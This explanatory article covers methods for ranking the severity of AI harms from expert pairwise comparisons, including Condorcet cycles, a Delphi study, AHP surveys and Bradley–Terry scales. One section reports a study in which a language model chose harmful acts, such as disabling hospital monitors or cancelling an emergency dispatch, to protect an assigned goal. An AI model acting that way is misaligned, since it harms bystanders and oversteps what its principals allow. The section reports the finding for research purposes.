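# Ranking the severity of AI harms from expert pairwise comparisons

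## What is a severity ranking made from pairwise comparisons?

A severity ranking puts harms in order of how bad each one would be if it occurred. For artificial intelligence (AI), the list might run from a chatbot's poor advice about a rash up to a city-wide blackout or an engineered epidemic. No instrument measures such different harms on one scale, so the ranking relies on human judgement, usually that of experts. In the pairwise method, each expert sees two harms at a time and says which is worse. A statistical model or a voting rule then combines the answers into one order. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave the technique a mathematical form in 1927. Its best-known difficulty is that a majority can judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, a problem already known from the study of elections in eighteenth-century France.

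An item on the list can be a hazard that nobody has yet seen, a past incident, a behaviour of an AI model or a question in a safety test.

### Severity, likelihood and concern

Official definitions treat severity as one component of risk, though people often confuse the two. In *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its guidance on AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that risk depends on how much harm an event would cause and how likely the event is. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the EU AI Act's similar definition of risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10, and NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* page warns that the system "is not a measure of risk".

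Expected harm is the severity of an event multiplied by its probability. An accident that would kill 10,000 people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening this year has an expected toll of ten deaths. So does an accident that would kill 20 people and has a one-in-two chance of happening this year. But the first is 500 times as severe by the count of deaths, so a severity ranking should put it well above the second.

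Surveys can unintentionally mix severity with likelihood. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the others' anonymous replies. The 272 experts covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The study's "mean severity" is the average level, weighted by those percentages. An expert who gives a risk a 25% chance of being catastrophic and a 75% chance of being negligible arrives at a mean of 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2, the same as an expert who is certain of minor harm (level 2). Mean severity is therefore an expected level of harm, which combines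 severity with likelihood. Competitive dynamics (AI developers racing one another) and dangerous capabilities tie at the top of the study's list at 3.49, although the panel gave the first a 16.6% chance of catastrophe and the second 21.5%.

Concern also differs from severity. Saeri and colleagues asked every expert to pick the three risks that worried them most. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 8th out of 24 by number of picks but 20th by mean severity. The experts may have picked what was most on their minds, or they may have cared about something that the severity scale left out; the study cannot separate these explanations. Differences in who answered could also explain part of the gap, since experts rated severity only within their own fields but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

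### What an organisation does with an order

The simplest use of a severity ranking is triage. Organisations cannot prevent every failure, and NIST advises them to give the highest risks the most urgent attention and the most thorough treatment. Risk depends on both likelihood and severity, but once an incident has happened, its priority depends almost entirely on severity because the likelihood is no longer in question. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses the gravest risks from its models, describes an incident plan with procedures for determining severity and alerting the right teams. OpenAI also uses severity to decide what to test first, and prioritises biological evaluations over chemical ones because the potential harm is greater.

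Legal definitions do not always rank harms by severity. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, but it does not rank them. An official who received one report of each kind at the same time would need some other basis for deciding which to handle first.

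A second use is to set a threshold for which risks count as severe. OpenAI uses two such thresholds. Its 2026 framework, written to meet legal requirements, counts a risk as severe if, among other things, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, sets a far higher threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Taken literally, the first equates one death with $20 million of damage, and the second equates one death or grave injury with something nearer $100 million. It would be unfair to read either figure as a considered price, but setting one threshold for different kinds of harm means comparing them, deliberately or not.

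Severity also supplies weights for tests of AI systems, so that a grave error costs a system more than a trivial one:

- Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested medical advice from AI systems and weighted mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24. Physicians assigned the tiers. The ratio came from a search for weights under which the ranking of the AI systems stayed stable.
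- *HALF* (2025), a fairness test for language models, sorts areas of use into three tiers and counts a severe area three times as heavily as a mild one, with moderate areas in between at two.
- *MME-Safety* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images as well as text, gives each sample a score from 0 to 10 for the consequences of the intent behind it. A language model, GPT-4o, did the scoring.

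Factors of 24 and 3 reflect very different opinions about how much worse "severe" is than "mild", even allowing for the different things these tests weigh. Setting weights requires knowing how much worse one harm is than another, as well as their order. Deciding which case to open first requires only the order, and setting a threshold requires the order and a cutoff.

### Comparisons, tallies and orders

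A pairwise comparison is one expert's judgment of which of two items is more severe. It does not record how severe either item is or how much they differ. A list of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three items have 3 pairs and the 24 risks in the Delphi study have 276.

Vague items make the comparison question unclear. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their category of weapons and cyberattacks ranges from state programmes for autonomous weapons to a lone person misusing an off-the-shelf tool. Two experts who compare that category with loss of privacy may be picturing different events. Severity also depends on the setting. Under *HALF*, a translation system moves into the severe tier when a hospital uses it for consent forms or a court uses it for asylum papers. A usable item therefore specifies roughly what happens, where, and on what scale. Experts also need instructions to assume that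 both harms have occurred, or their answers will partly reflect how likely each harm is.

The organiser tallies the experts' answers in a table with a row and a column for every item. Each cell holds the number of experts who judged the row's item worse than the column's. The majority margin for a pair is the number of experts who judged the first item worse minus the number who judged the second worse. If nine experts split 6 to 3, the margin is 3, or −3 if the items are taken in the opposite order. When all nine experts answer, the margin is always odd, so no pair can tie.

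Turning these counts into a list requires the judgements to be transitive, meaning that whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is also worse than C. Heights and prices can be put in order because they have this property. Judgements that break the rule form a cycle, in which A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. An expert who compares three items in pairs makes three judgements with two possible answers each, so there are eight possible sets of answers. Six of these match the six possible orders of the items, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction.

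A total order ranks every item above or below every other. A partial order leaves some pairs unranked. For example, it might rank an epidemic above both a blackout and a fraud without ranking the blackout against the fraud. An unranked pair is different from a tie, which is a judgement that two harms are equally bad. An official can reasonably treat tied harms alike, but two unranked harms may differ greatly in severity even though nobody has managed to establish the difference.

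### Nine experts and three harms

A small invented panel is enough to show where the trouble starts. Nine experts have to rank three harms:

- A, an AI-assisted release of a pathogen
- B, an AI-run attack on a power grid
- C, AI-driven disinformation in an election

The panel is imaginary, but companies already plan for harms like these. OpenAI's 2026 framework includes biological attacks, cyberattacks on critical systems and election interference among its risks. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for the first two. It places election interference under manipulation, and says its method for that category is still at an early stage.

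The experts fall into three camps.

| Number of experts | Worst | Second | Least severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

The panel members could disagree in this way without any of them being mistaken. The four may be counting deaths. The three may believe that health agencies would contain the release, while a long blackout would shut down water, hospitals and payments at the same time. The other two may think that a country can recover from the deaths and rebuild its grid but might never regain an honest government. Saeri and colleagues faced the same problem when they built their scale. They asked how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and treated the answer as a difficult judgement that any such scale requires.

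Now take the harms two at a time. The four experts in the first row and the two in the last all place A above B, so A is worse than B by 6 to 3. The first two rows place B above C, which makes 7 to 2. For C against A, the three and the two outvote the four, by 5 to 4. The full table of tallies looks like this:

| Judged worse than: | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 4 |
| B | 3 | – | 7 |
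| C | 5 | 2 | – |

The majority margins are 3 for A over B, 5 for B over C, and 1 for C over A. These majorities form a cycle, even though each of the nine experts has a transitive order.

This is Condorcet's paradox, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents the smallest version, with the same three orders and one voter for each, so that every majority is 2 to 1. There the situation is completely symmetrical, and nothing in the votes favours one item over another. The nine-expert panel is lopsided: one link of its circle rests on a margin of 5 and another on a margin of 1, a single expert's change of mind away from reversing. (Cycles can have other causes, such as one expert answering inconsistently, but none is at work here.)

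Whichever harm is ranked first, a majority of the panel judges another harm worse. Five of the nine experts judge C worse than A, six judge A worse than B, and seven judge B worse than C. Running the comparisons as a knockout doesn't solve this, because the result depends on which pair the chair compares first, even though the experts' opinions stay the same. If the chair starts with A against B and then compares the winner with C, C comes out worst. Starting with B against C makes A the worst, and starting with C against A makes B the worst. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Kenneth Arrow defended transitivity for much the same reason, arguing that it makes a group's choice independent of the path by which the group reaches it.

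Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for merging experts' individual orders of three or more items can meet all five of these conditions: it works for every possible combination of orders, it always returns an order (ties allowed), it follows the experts wherever they are unanimous, it prevents any one expert from dictating the result, and it ranks each pair solely by how the experts ordered that pair. Any rule that meets the first two conditions, including this one, must break at least one of the last three.

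## How do experts rank AI harms by severity today?

Researchers today usually rank AI harms by giving experts a scale, having them rate the harms one at a time, and sorting the harms by average rating. Because numbers always have a transitive order, this method cannot produce a cycle like the one in the nine-expert example. But it depends on the experts using the scale in the same way, and on the scale weighing deaths, money and rights sensibly against one another.

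Studies of AI harms rarely use pairwise comparison. A search of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no study in which AI safety experts compared hazards two at a time and said which was more severe. The search was not exhaustive, so such a study may exist. In the nearest matches, the public or a language model did the judging, or the judges assessed something else.

### What the Delphi panel had to judge

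The most detailed of the rating studies is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. The experts included staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, university researchers, government policymakers, and risk managers from finance and other large companies, according to the study team's own summary, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. To qualify, an expert needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

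The 24 risks come from a taxonomy that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The researchers asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the next five years, as quoted in MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*. Experts divided their 100 points twice, once for each of two futures. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no safeguards aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short because a specific figure, such as a share of national income, might have anchored the answers. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

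After each of the first two rounds, the researchers sent the panel histograms of everyone's ratings and the anonymous written reasons for them. Experts could then revise their ratings or keep them. Repeating the process helps separate real disagreement from differences in how people read a definition. The researchers pre-filled later rounds with each expert's previous answers, which saved time but also made keeping those answers the easiest choice.

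Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. This avoids asking a specialist in election interference, for example, to rate environmental harm, on which they may have little to offer. But it also means that the final order compares averages from partly different groups of people. If specialists in one field give high ratings more readily than specialists in another, their risk ranks higher for reasons unrelated to its severity. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own fields. The order would not change if every field exaggerated to the same degree, but there is no reason to expect that.

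### One scale for deaths, money and rights

The five levels had to cover ten areas of harm:

- death and injury
- damage to infrastructure
- damage to property
- lost money
- harm to the environment
- abusive or malicious content
- unequal treatment of different groups
- violations of human and civil rights
- erosion of democratic norms
- loss of privacy

Saeri and colleagues adapted the scale from two existing ones, including a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm ranged up to a million deaths, or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage such as the global collapse of democracy.

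Read literally, these anchors put odd prices on human life. Substantial harm starts at one casualty or $1 million, while catastrophic harm starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. OpenAI's 2026 threshold for a severe risk, read the same way, came to $20 million per death, 200 times as much. Nobody meant these figures as prices, but few people would think a loss of $100 billion is as bad as a million deaths. On this scale, an expert picturing a financial crash reaches the top level far more easily than one picturing a massacre, so risks that do their damage mainly through money may rank higher than they should.

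The researchers concede the general point, giving the example of "authoritarian lock-in", a tyranny that its subjects can no longer remove. They say it might belong beside 100 million deaths instead of one million. They also suspect that some experts relied on whichever area was easiest to quantify, and that people can picture the thresholds more easily for security threats than for slow social change. They think fixing the scale properly would take a separate Delphi study devoted solely to agreeing on it.

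A smaller flaw is that the severity scale has no level for some financial losses, such as a loss of $50 billion. This gap arose from the pilot, in which six experts explained their reasoning aloud. The threshold for catastrophe was originally $10 billion, but some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers therefore raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" band unchanged.

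The scale failed outright for one of the 24 risks, harm to AI systems themselves, which none of the ten areas covers. Experts were instructed to use the human rights column and adjust it where appropriate, but many found they could not. Saeri and colleagues left the result out of their main charts and warn against reading the low rating as a judgement that the issue is unimportant.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores past incidents on a similar five-level severity scale, also based on CSET's work. This shared basis makes forecasts and incident scores easier to compare, but it also makes any agreement between them fairly weak evidence that either balances deaths, money and rights correctly.

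### What the panel concluded

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The five with the highest mean severity were these:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
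| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The five means are almost equal, and the order depends on which column is used for sorting. Competitive dynamics is joint first by mean severity but fourth by the chance of catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* chart plots the mean against the combined probability of substantial, severe and catastrophic harm. In its worked example, a risk with a mean of 2.55 has a 50% chance of doing at least substantial harm. These are all reasonable ways to summarize the same answers, so a reader who wants a single list has to choose one.

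Some of the items are also awkward to rank against each other. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system helping someone to make a bioweapon could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons and cyberattacks. Competitive dynamics is hard to rank for a different reason. A race between developers does most of its harm by making other items on the list more likely, so ranking it against those items means comparing a cause with its possible effects.

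Mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. They also changed the order of the risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about ten percentage points, while environmental harm, which is outside the top five in the table, ended level with dangerous capabilities and weapons at 12%. Inequality and unemployment stood at 11%, and no risk fell below 5%. The experts may have thought the race between developers unusually easy to fix, or its estimate may have fallen further because it started high. The study's results are consistent with both explanations. Because mean severity also reflects likelihood, part of its drop may come from harms becoming less likely rather than milder.

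The probabilities deserve some caution because the panel consisted of specialists in AI risk. Saeri and colleagues note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, although they set a higher threshold for catastrophe, in one case 800 million deaths. This matters less for a ranking, since a uniform exaggeration would not change the order. The experts' disagreement over how many points to put on catastrophe is more worrying, because they disagreed most about that level and it affects the mean most. The researchers formally tested for consensus in other parts of the survey but not on severity, because they judged the test unsuitable for answers in the form of probability distributions.

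One way to check an expert ranking is to compare it with what has gone wrong. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, puts out a top ten of risks in software that uses large language models, based on a vote of practitioners. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared that vote with publicly reported incidents and found weak agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was about 0.20, with an interval that included zero. The analysis suggests that voters may favour risks they have read about recently or saw on last year's list. That may well be true, but incident records mostly show how often something happens and gets reported. A rare risk can still be severe, so a poor match with the records is only weak evidence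 against experts' judgement of severity.

### A public vote in pairs

Members of the public have compared AI concerns in pairs, though the best-known exercise is now mainly of historical interest. The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into technology, describes it in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans voted, chosen to match the national population by age, gender, income and region. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider the results and respond to them.

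Participants voted on All Our Ideas, a website for "wiki surveys", in which voters can add their own items. The site showed them the start of a sentence about what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public", and they picked the ending they preferred from two options. The organisers supplied 92 statements, and participants added 44 more that passed moderation. The resulting 136 statements form 9,180 possible pairs, so each voter could see only a small fraction of them.

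The site then gave every statement a Priority Score, which the Collective Intelligence Project says is based on the ratio of wins to losses. The published scores range from 20 to 67 and seem to be win percentages, so a statement scoring 67 would have won about two-thirds of its comparisons. A win rate is similar to the Borda count, which adds up an item's wins, but it adjusts for some statements appearing more often than others. It does not adjust for the strength of the statements each one was compared with, so a mediocre statement that happened to face weak ones would score well.

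The highest score, 67, went to a participant's statement that people should fully understand what AI systems are, because relying too much on something they do not understand "is a huge concern". Sufficient regulation came second with 66, followed by controls for fact-checking and for detecting hate speech and violence (64), using AI to help people and not hurt them (64), and preventing its use for "subversive purposes" (63). The lowest score, 20, went to a call to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild".

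Participants wrote all five of the top statements, although they contributed only about a third of the pool. Perhaps ordinary people are better than researchers at putting their own worries into words. The statements added later may also have received fewer votes, and scores based on few votes tend to be further from their eventual values, either too high or too low.

Several of the statements combine different demands, so it is unclear which part a voter liked. The third-placed statement covers fact-checking, hate speech, planned violence, live-streamed violence and harmful questions. Wording also seems to have mattered. "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" scored only 35, far below the milder call for regulation. Voters may have rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, or they may have voted against the statement because it does not finish the sentence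 it was meant to complete.

The organisers also sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, understanding and governance had the highest average scores, and misuse scored highest among the categories that described a particular type of risk. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific danger. But the question pushed people toward that answer, because a sentence about making AI safe prompts people to name remedies at least as much as harms. Overreliance came first here, while the experts in the Delphi study ranked overreliance and unsafe use 20th of 24 by mean severity. These results do not really contradict each other, because they come from different people answering different questions more than two years apart.

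### Specialists who compared in pairs

*Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI* (2025), a small study of academics, is the closest thing to an expert panel comparing AI hazards. The academics compared six "challenges" in pairs, judging which was more important and by how much.

The study borrowed its comparisons from the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a decision method developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty. In AHP, the expert says not just which of two items is more important but how many times as important it is, from 1 (equally important) to 9. If someone rates privacy three times as important as jobs, and jobs twice as important as infrastructure, then they should rate privacy six times as important as infrastructure, but people are rarely this consistent. The method puts the ratios in a square table A and finds the weights w that satisfy Aw = λw, where λ is the table's largest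 eigenvalue. With n items, λ equals n if the answers are perfectly consistent and is higher if they aren't. The consistency index measures the excess as (λ − n)/(n − 1). Dividing this by the average index of randomly filled tables gives the consistency ratio, which by convention is acceptable if it is under 0.1.

A cycle in the judgments fails this consistency check. Suppose an expert calls A three times as important as B, B three times as important as C, and C three times as important as A. Each row of the table adds up to 1 + 3 + 1/3, so λ is 4.33 and the consistency index is 0.67. Saaty's figure for random tables of three items is 0.58, which makes the ratio about 1.15, more than ten times the limit. The three items get equal weights, so the method detects the cycle but cannot rank them.

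The author sent the questionnaire to 52 academics in 15 countries, and 44 completed it. The author dropped six whose answers were too inconsistent, leaving 38. Each made 15 comparisons. Data privacy and security ranked first and ethical considerations second, and together they received 48.5% of the total weight. Regulation (17.1%) and economic disruption (16.6%) followed, then social and cultural resistance (9.3%) and limits on resources and infrastructure (8.5%). One participant rated all six equally important and got a perfect consistency score, so consistent answers are not necessarily informative.

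The study is limited evidence about severity. Its participants worked in fields such as engineering and economics and had some familiarity with AI, but were not specialists in its dangers. Two of the six items, cultural resistance and a shortage of computing resources, are largely obstacles to AI rather than harms it causes. Importance is also a looser idea than severity. Someone might call regulation important because it would prevent other harms, without considering it a harm.

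Another study used security experts to produce severity scores, but the experts compared features of attacks. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, modelled their scoring system on the one used for ordinary software vulnerabilities. Eight specialists in cybersecurity and attacks on machine learning answered questions such as which of two kinds of access an attacker would find harder to obtain. The researchers averaged the resulting weights across the panel and combined them into a score for each type of attack. The experts agreed strongly, with a Kendall's W of 0.75, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

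The scores reflect ease of attack more than damage, so much of what Bitton and colleagues call severity is closer to likelihood. The highest scores went to attacks that work from outside, with almost no access to the system. Poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, scored fairly low despite its impact because the attacker must be able to write to that data. The scores are still useful to a defender deciding what to guard against.

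Both AHP studies also reduced inconsistency in their data before ranking anything. The academic survey excluded its six most inconsistent respondents, and Bitton and colleagues asked any expert whose consistency ratio exceeded 0.1 to revise their answers until it no longer did. Some of those inconsistencies were surely slips, but others may have occurred because two items were hard to compare, and the published results don't show which.

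*Decision Matrix for Prioritizing Generative AI Risks in Higher Education* also uses AHP, ranking 24 risks under six headings. It gives the most weight to academic integrity (29%), followed by data protection and bias (19% each). These priorities suit a university but would make little sense as a general ranking of AI harms.

### Severity scales from a language model

The cleanest pairwise severity scale for AI harms comes from a language model's judgements. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct compare every pair of 22 harmful acts, 231 pairs in all. Eighteen were things an AI agent might do, such as leaking a meeting schedule, impersonating an executive, disabling a hospital's patient monitors for an hour, or cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. The other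 four were reference points, ranging from making a person wait ten minutes for an online service to causing a hundred deaths.

The researchers put each pair to the model in five wordings and in both orders, making ten prompts per pair. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer, not just the letter it chose, and averaged this over the ten prompts, so a pair might come out at 95 to 5 or at 55 to 45. Then they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score so that the difference between two scores predicts the odds of one item being chosen over the other.

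A single scale fit the answers almost perfectly. The fitted order matched the model's preference in 98% of the pairs, and the four or five exceptions were between harms that the model rated nearly equal. When the researchers left some comparisons out of the fitting, the scale predicted their direction correctly 96.0% of the time. The ranking hardly changed when they dropped any one wording or reversed the order of the options, with rank correlations of at least 0.96.

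The choice of harms made a good fit easier. Jaipersaud and Creager wrote their 18 acts in six categories, with a low, a middle and a high tier in each, so many pairs compared a trivial harm with a grave one. It is easy to rank a hundred deaths above a ten-minute delay. A list of only disasters, like the pathogen release, grid attack and election disinformation in the nine-expert example, would be a much harder test. Some prompts also asked which act would be "worse to perform". That is partly a question about wrongdoing, and a serious wrong can cause little damage.

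The scale has one advantage over the human rankings: the researchers tested it against other behaviour. They built a similar scale for the importance of 14 goals, then gave the model dilemmas in which it could save a goal only by committing one of the harms. A simple sum, in which goal importance counted towards the harmful act and harm severity counted against it, explained more than half of the variation in the model's choices on dilemmas not used to fit it. So the severity scores captured something that influenced those choices, at least when the model had to answer with a single letter.

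*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), an earlier work in the same line, fits utilities, which are numbers for how much a model prefers one outcome to another, and treats them as the end result. Jaipersaud and Creager instead use their scale to predict what the model will do when a goal conflicts with avoiding a harm. Benchmark builders use a related technique to rank AI outputs by harmfulness. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge and combined its verdicts with Elo ratings, the running scores used in chess.

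Using a language model instead of an expert panel could save money, but the little evidence on whether their answers would match is not encouraging. *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI* put its 15 comparisons to four AI systems as well as to the academics. Both groups ranked privacy first, but the academics ranked ethics second and regulation third, while the AI systems ranked economic disruption second and regulation last. The study is too limited to settle the question, since it tested only four systems from 2024 on six loosely defined items.

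A high consistency score would not settle the question either. The 98% figure measures only how consistent one model's judgments are with each other, and that model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is now well behind the best. Each of the nine experts in the invented panel was also perfectly consistent, but their combined votes still formed a cycle.

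## Why ask for comparisons instead of ratings, and which pairs?

The main argument for comparisons is that experts use rating scales differently. Two experts can agree about which of two harms is worse, yet one rates them 5 and 4 and the other rates them 3 and 2. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5, with a written rubric to consult. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. (Three groups of five experts rated different paintings, which may explain some of the spread.)

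The same person may also rate an item differently the second time they see it. In *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had online workers rate how positive or negative words and phrases were, from −4 to 4, and showed them 180 of the terms twice. In 37% of cases the second rating differed from the first, by 1.27 points on average.

If experts rate only the harms they know, as in the Delphi study, those who give high ratings can push their own fields up the list. Even when everyone rates every harm, the averages can mislead if some experts use more of the scale than others. Suppose two experts give harm A a 4 and harm B a 3, while a third gives A a 1 and B a 5. B has the higher average, 3.67 to 3, although two of the three experts think A is worse. In a pairwise count each expert has one vote, so A wins 2 to 1. This is an improvement if the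 third expert just likes extreme numbers, but it loses important information if B really is far worse and only the third expert has noticed.

The main argument against comparisons is that they don't show how severe any harm is in absolute terms. The nine-expert panel's tallies of 6–3, 7–2 and 5–4 could equally have come from comparing three trivial software glitches. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model doesn't solve this because, as Jaipersaud and Creager point out, adding the same number to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no absolute zero. An organisation that wants to know which harms cross a threshold needs other information.

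One remedy is to include anchors, items whose level the experts already agree on. For each quality they studied, Zhao and colleagues chose up to six paintings whose ratings varied little between raters, and used them to convert comparison scores to the 1–5 scale. Scores calculated in two ways then differed by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without anchors. The anchors barely changed the order of the paintings. For AI harms, the anchors could come from the five levels in the Delphi study, but they would carry over the odd rate at which that scale equates deaths with dollars.

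Comparisons also take longer. Zhao and colleagues' experts spent about 7 hours in total rating paintings and 108 hours comparing them. Comparing a pair took roughly as long as rating a single painting, but each expert had 50 paintings to rate and 612 pairs to compare.

### Where comparisons helped

The experiments that pit the two methods against each other mostly concern pictures, words and political texts, so they are indirect evidence about harms.

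In an early example, Carlson and Montgomery (2017) paid online workers to compare political texts, including advertisements for US Senate candidates (*A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding*). *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rank correlation between the resulting scores and experts' direct ratings was 0.85 for how negative the advertisements were and 0.77 for how much fear people expressed in survey answers about immigration. So comparisons by non-experts can come fairly close to expert ratings, but we can't tell from these correlations which method is right when the two differ.

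Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared ratings with best–worst scaling, in which people see several items (here four) and pick the highest and lowest. They collected the same number of answers by each method for 3,207 words and phrases, then repeatedly split the answers into random halves and checked how closely the two halves' rankings agreed. The average correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much larger for awkward items such as positive phrases containing a negation ("nothing wrong", for example), where the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

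Zhao and colleagues had the same experts both rate and compare the same paintings. The experts agreed with each other more when comparing (Kendall's W of 0.795) than when rating (0.697). Agreement improved most for overall quality and artistic conception and least for colour, which suggests that comparisons help most when the criterion is vague. Severity is a vague criterion, so comparisons may help there too.

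This evidence for comparisons has some limits. Each expert compared a painting about 24 times on each quality but rated it only once, so errors in the comparisons had more chance to cancel out. When Zhao and colleagues turned the ratings into implied comparisons and checked agreement pair by pair, experts still agreed more on the direct comparisons, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.373 against 0.306. But the average Kendall correlation between two experts' rankings was almost the same for both methods (0.552 against 0.532). The experts also did all their ratings first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. Finally, high agreement doesn't show that the judgments are accurate, because experts with a shared blind spot can agree and still be wrong.

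*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparing captions was faster and more consistent than rating them. In *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (2023), Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues also favour comparisons, but they tested them against a majority vote on labels rather than an average of ratings.

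The results for language models are less clear. Licht and colleagues asked five models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families to score political texts, including advertisements, from 1 to 9. The scores clustered on a few numbers, and one model gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Comparisons worked better than these raw scores. But when the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, the results matched or beat comparisons. On the advertisements, the largest Qwen model's weighted scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the human scale, against 0.87 for its comparisons. The human scale came from comparisons, which if anything should have favoured the pairwise method.

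Newer models may behave differently. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested judges including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash on people's emotional reactions to news. A scale built from five models' comparisons agreed with human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores did. Anyone using a model as a judge should probably try both methods on a sample humans have already scored.

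### How many pairs, and which ones?

The 24 risks in the Delphi study make 276 pairs. At 25 seconds each, roughly the pace of the painting experts, one person would need almost two hours. The guidelines for expert panels cited in van Dorp's *An overview of Paired Comparison Methods* limit a session to two hours. Comparing harms that are each described in a paragraph could easily take longer.

The organiser can instead give each expert a subset of the pairs. In a balanced design, every harm appears equally often, and as often on the left of the screen as on the right. With 24 harms, an expert might get 60 pairs in which each harm appears five times. A random subset is easier to set up, but some harms will get fewer comparisons than others by chance. This imbalance can shift the fitted scores if the answers contain a cycle. The chosen pairs must also link every harm to every other, either directly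 or through other harms. If experts compare biological harms only with each other and media harms only with each other, no method can place one group above the other.

Experts can compare only some of the pairs and still recover most of the ranking, as long as those pairs link the items well. Zhao and colleagues used about half of the possible pairs. They had first run a trial with a model in place of the experts, in which the ranking from half the pairs had a correlation of 0.986 with the ranking from all of them. Much smaller numbers of comparisons are common in educational assessment, where teachers compare pupils' essays. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 101 datasets, which suggested that about 10 comparisons per item are generally enough for a reliable scale.

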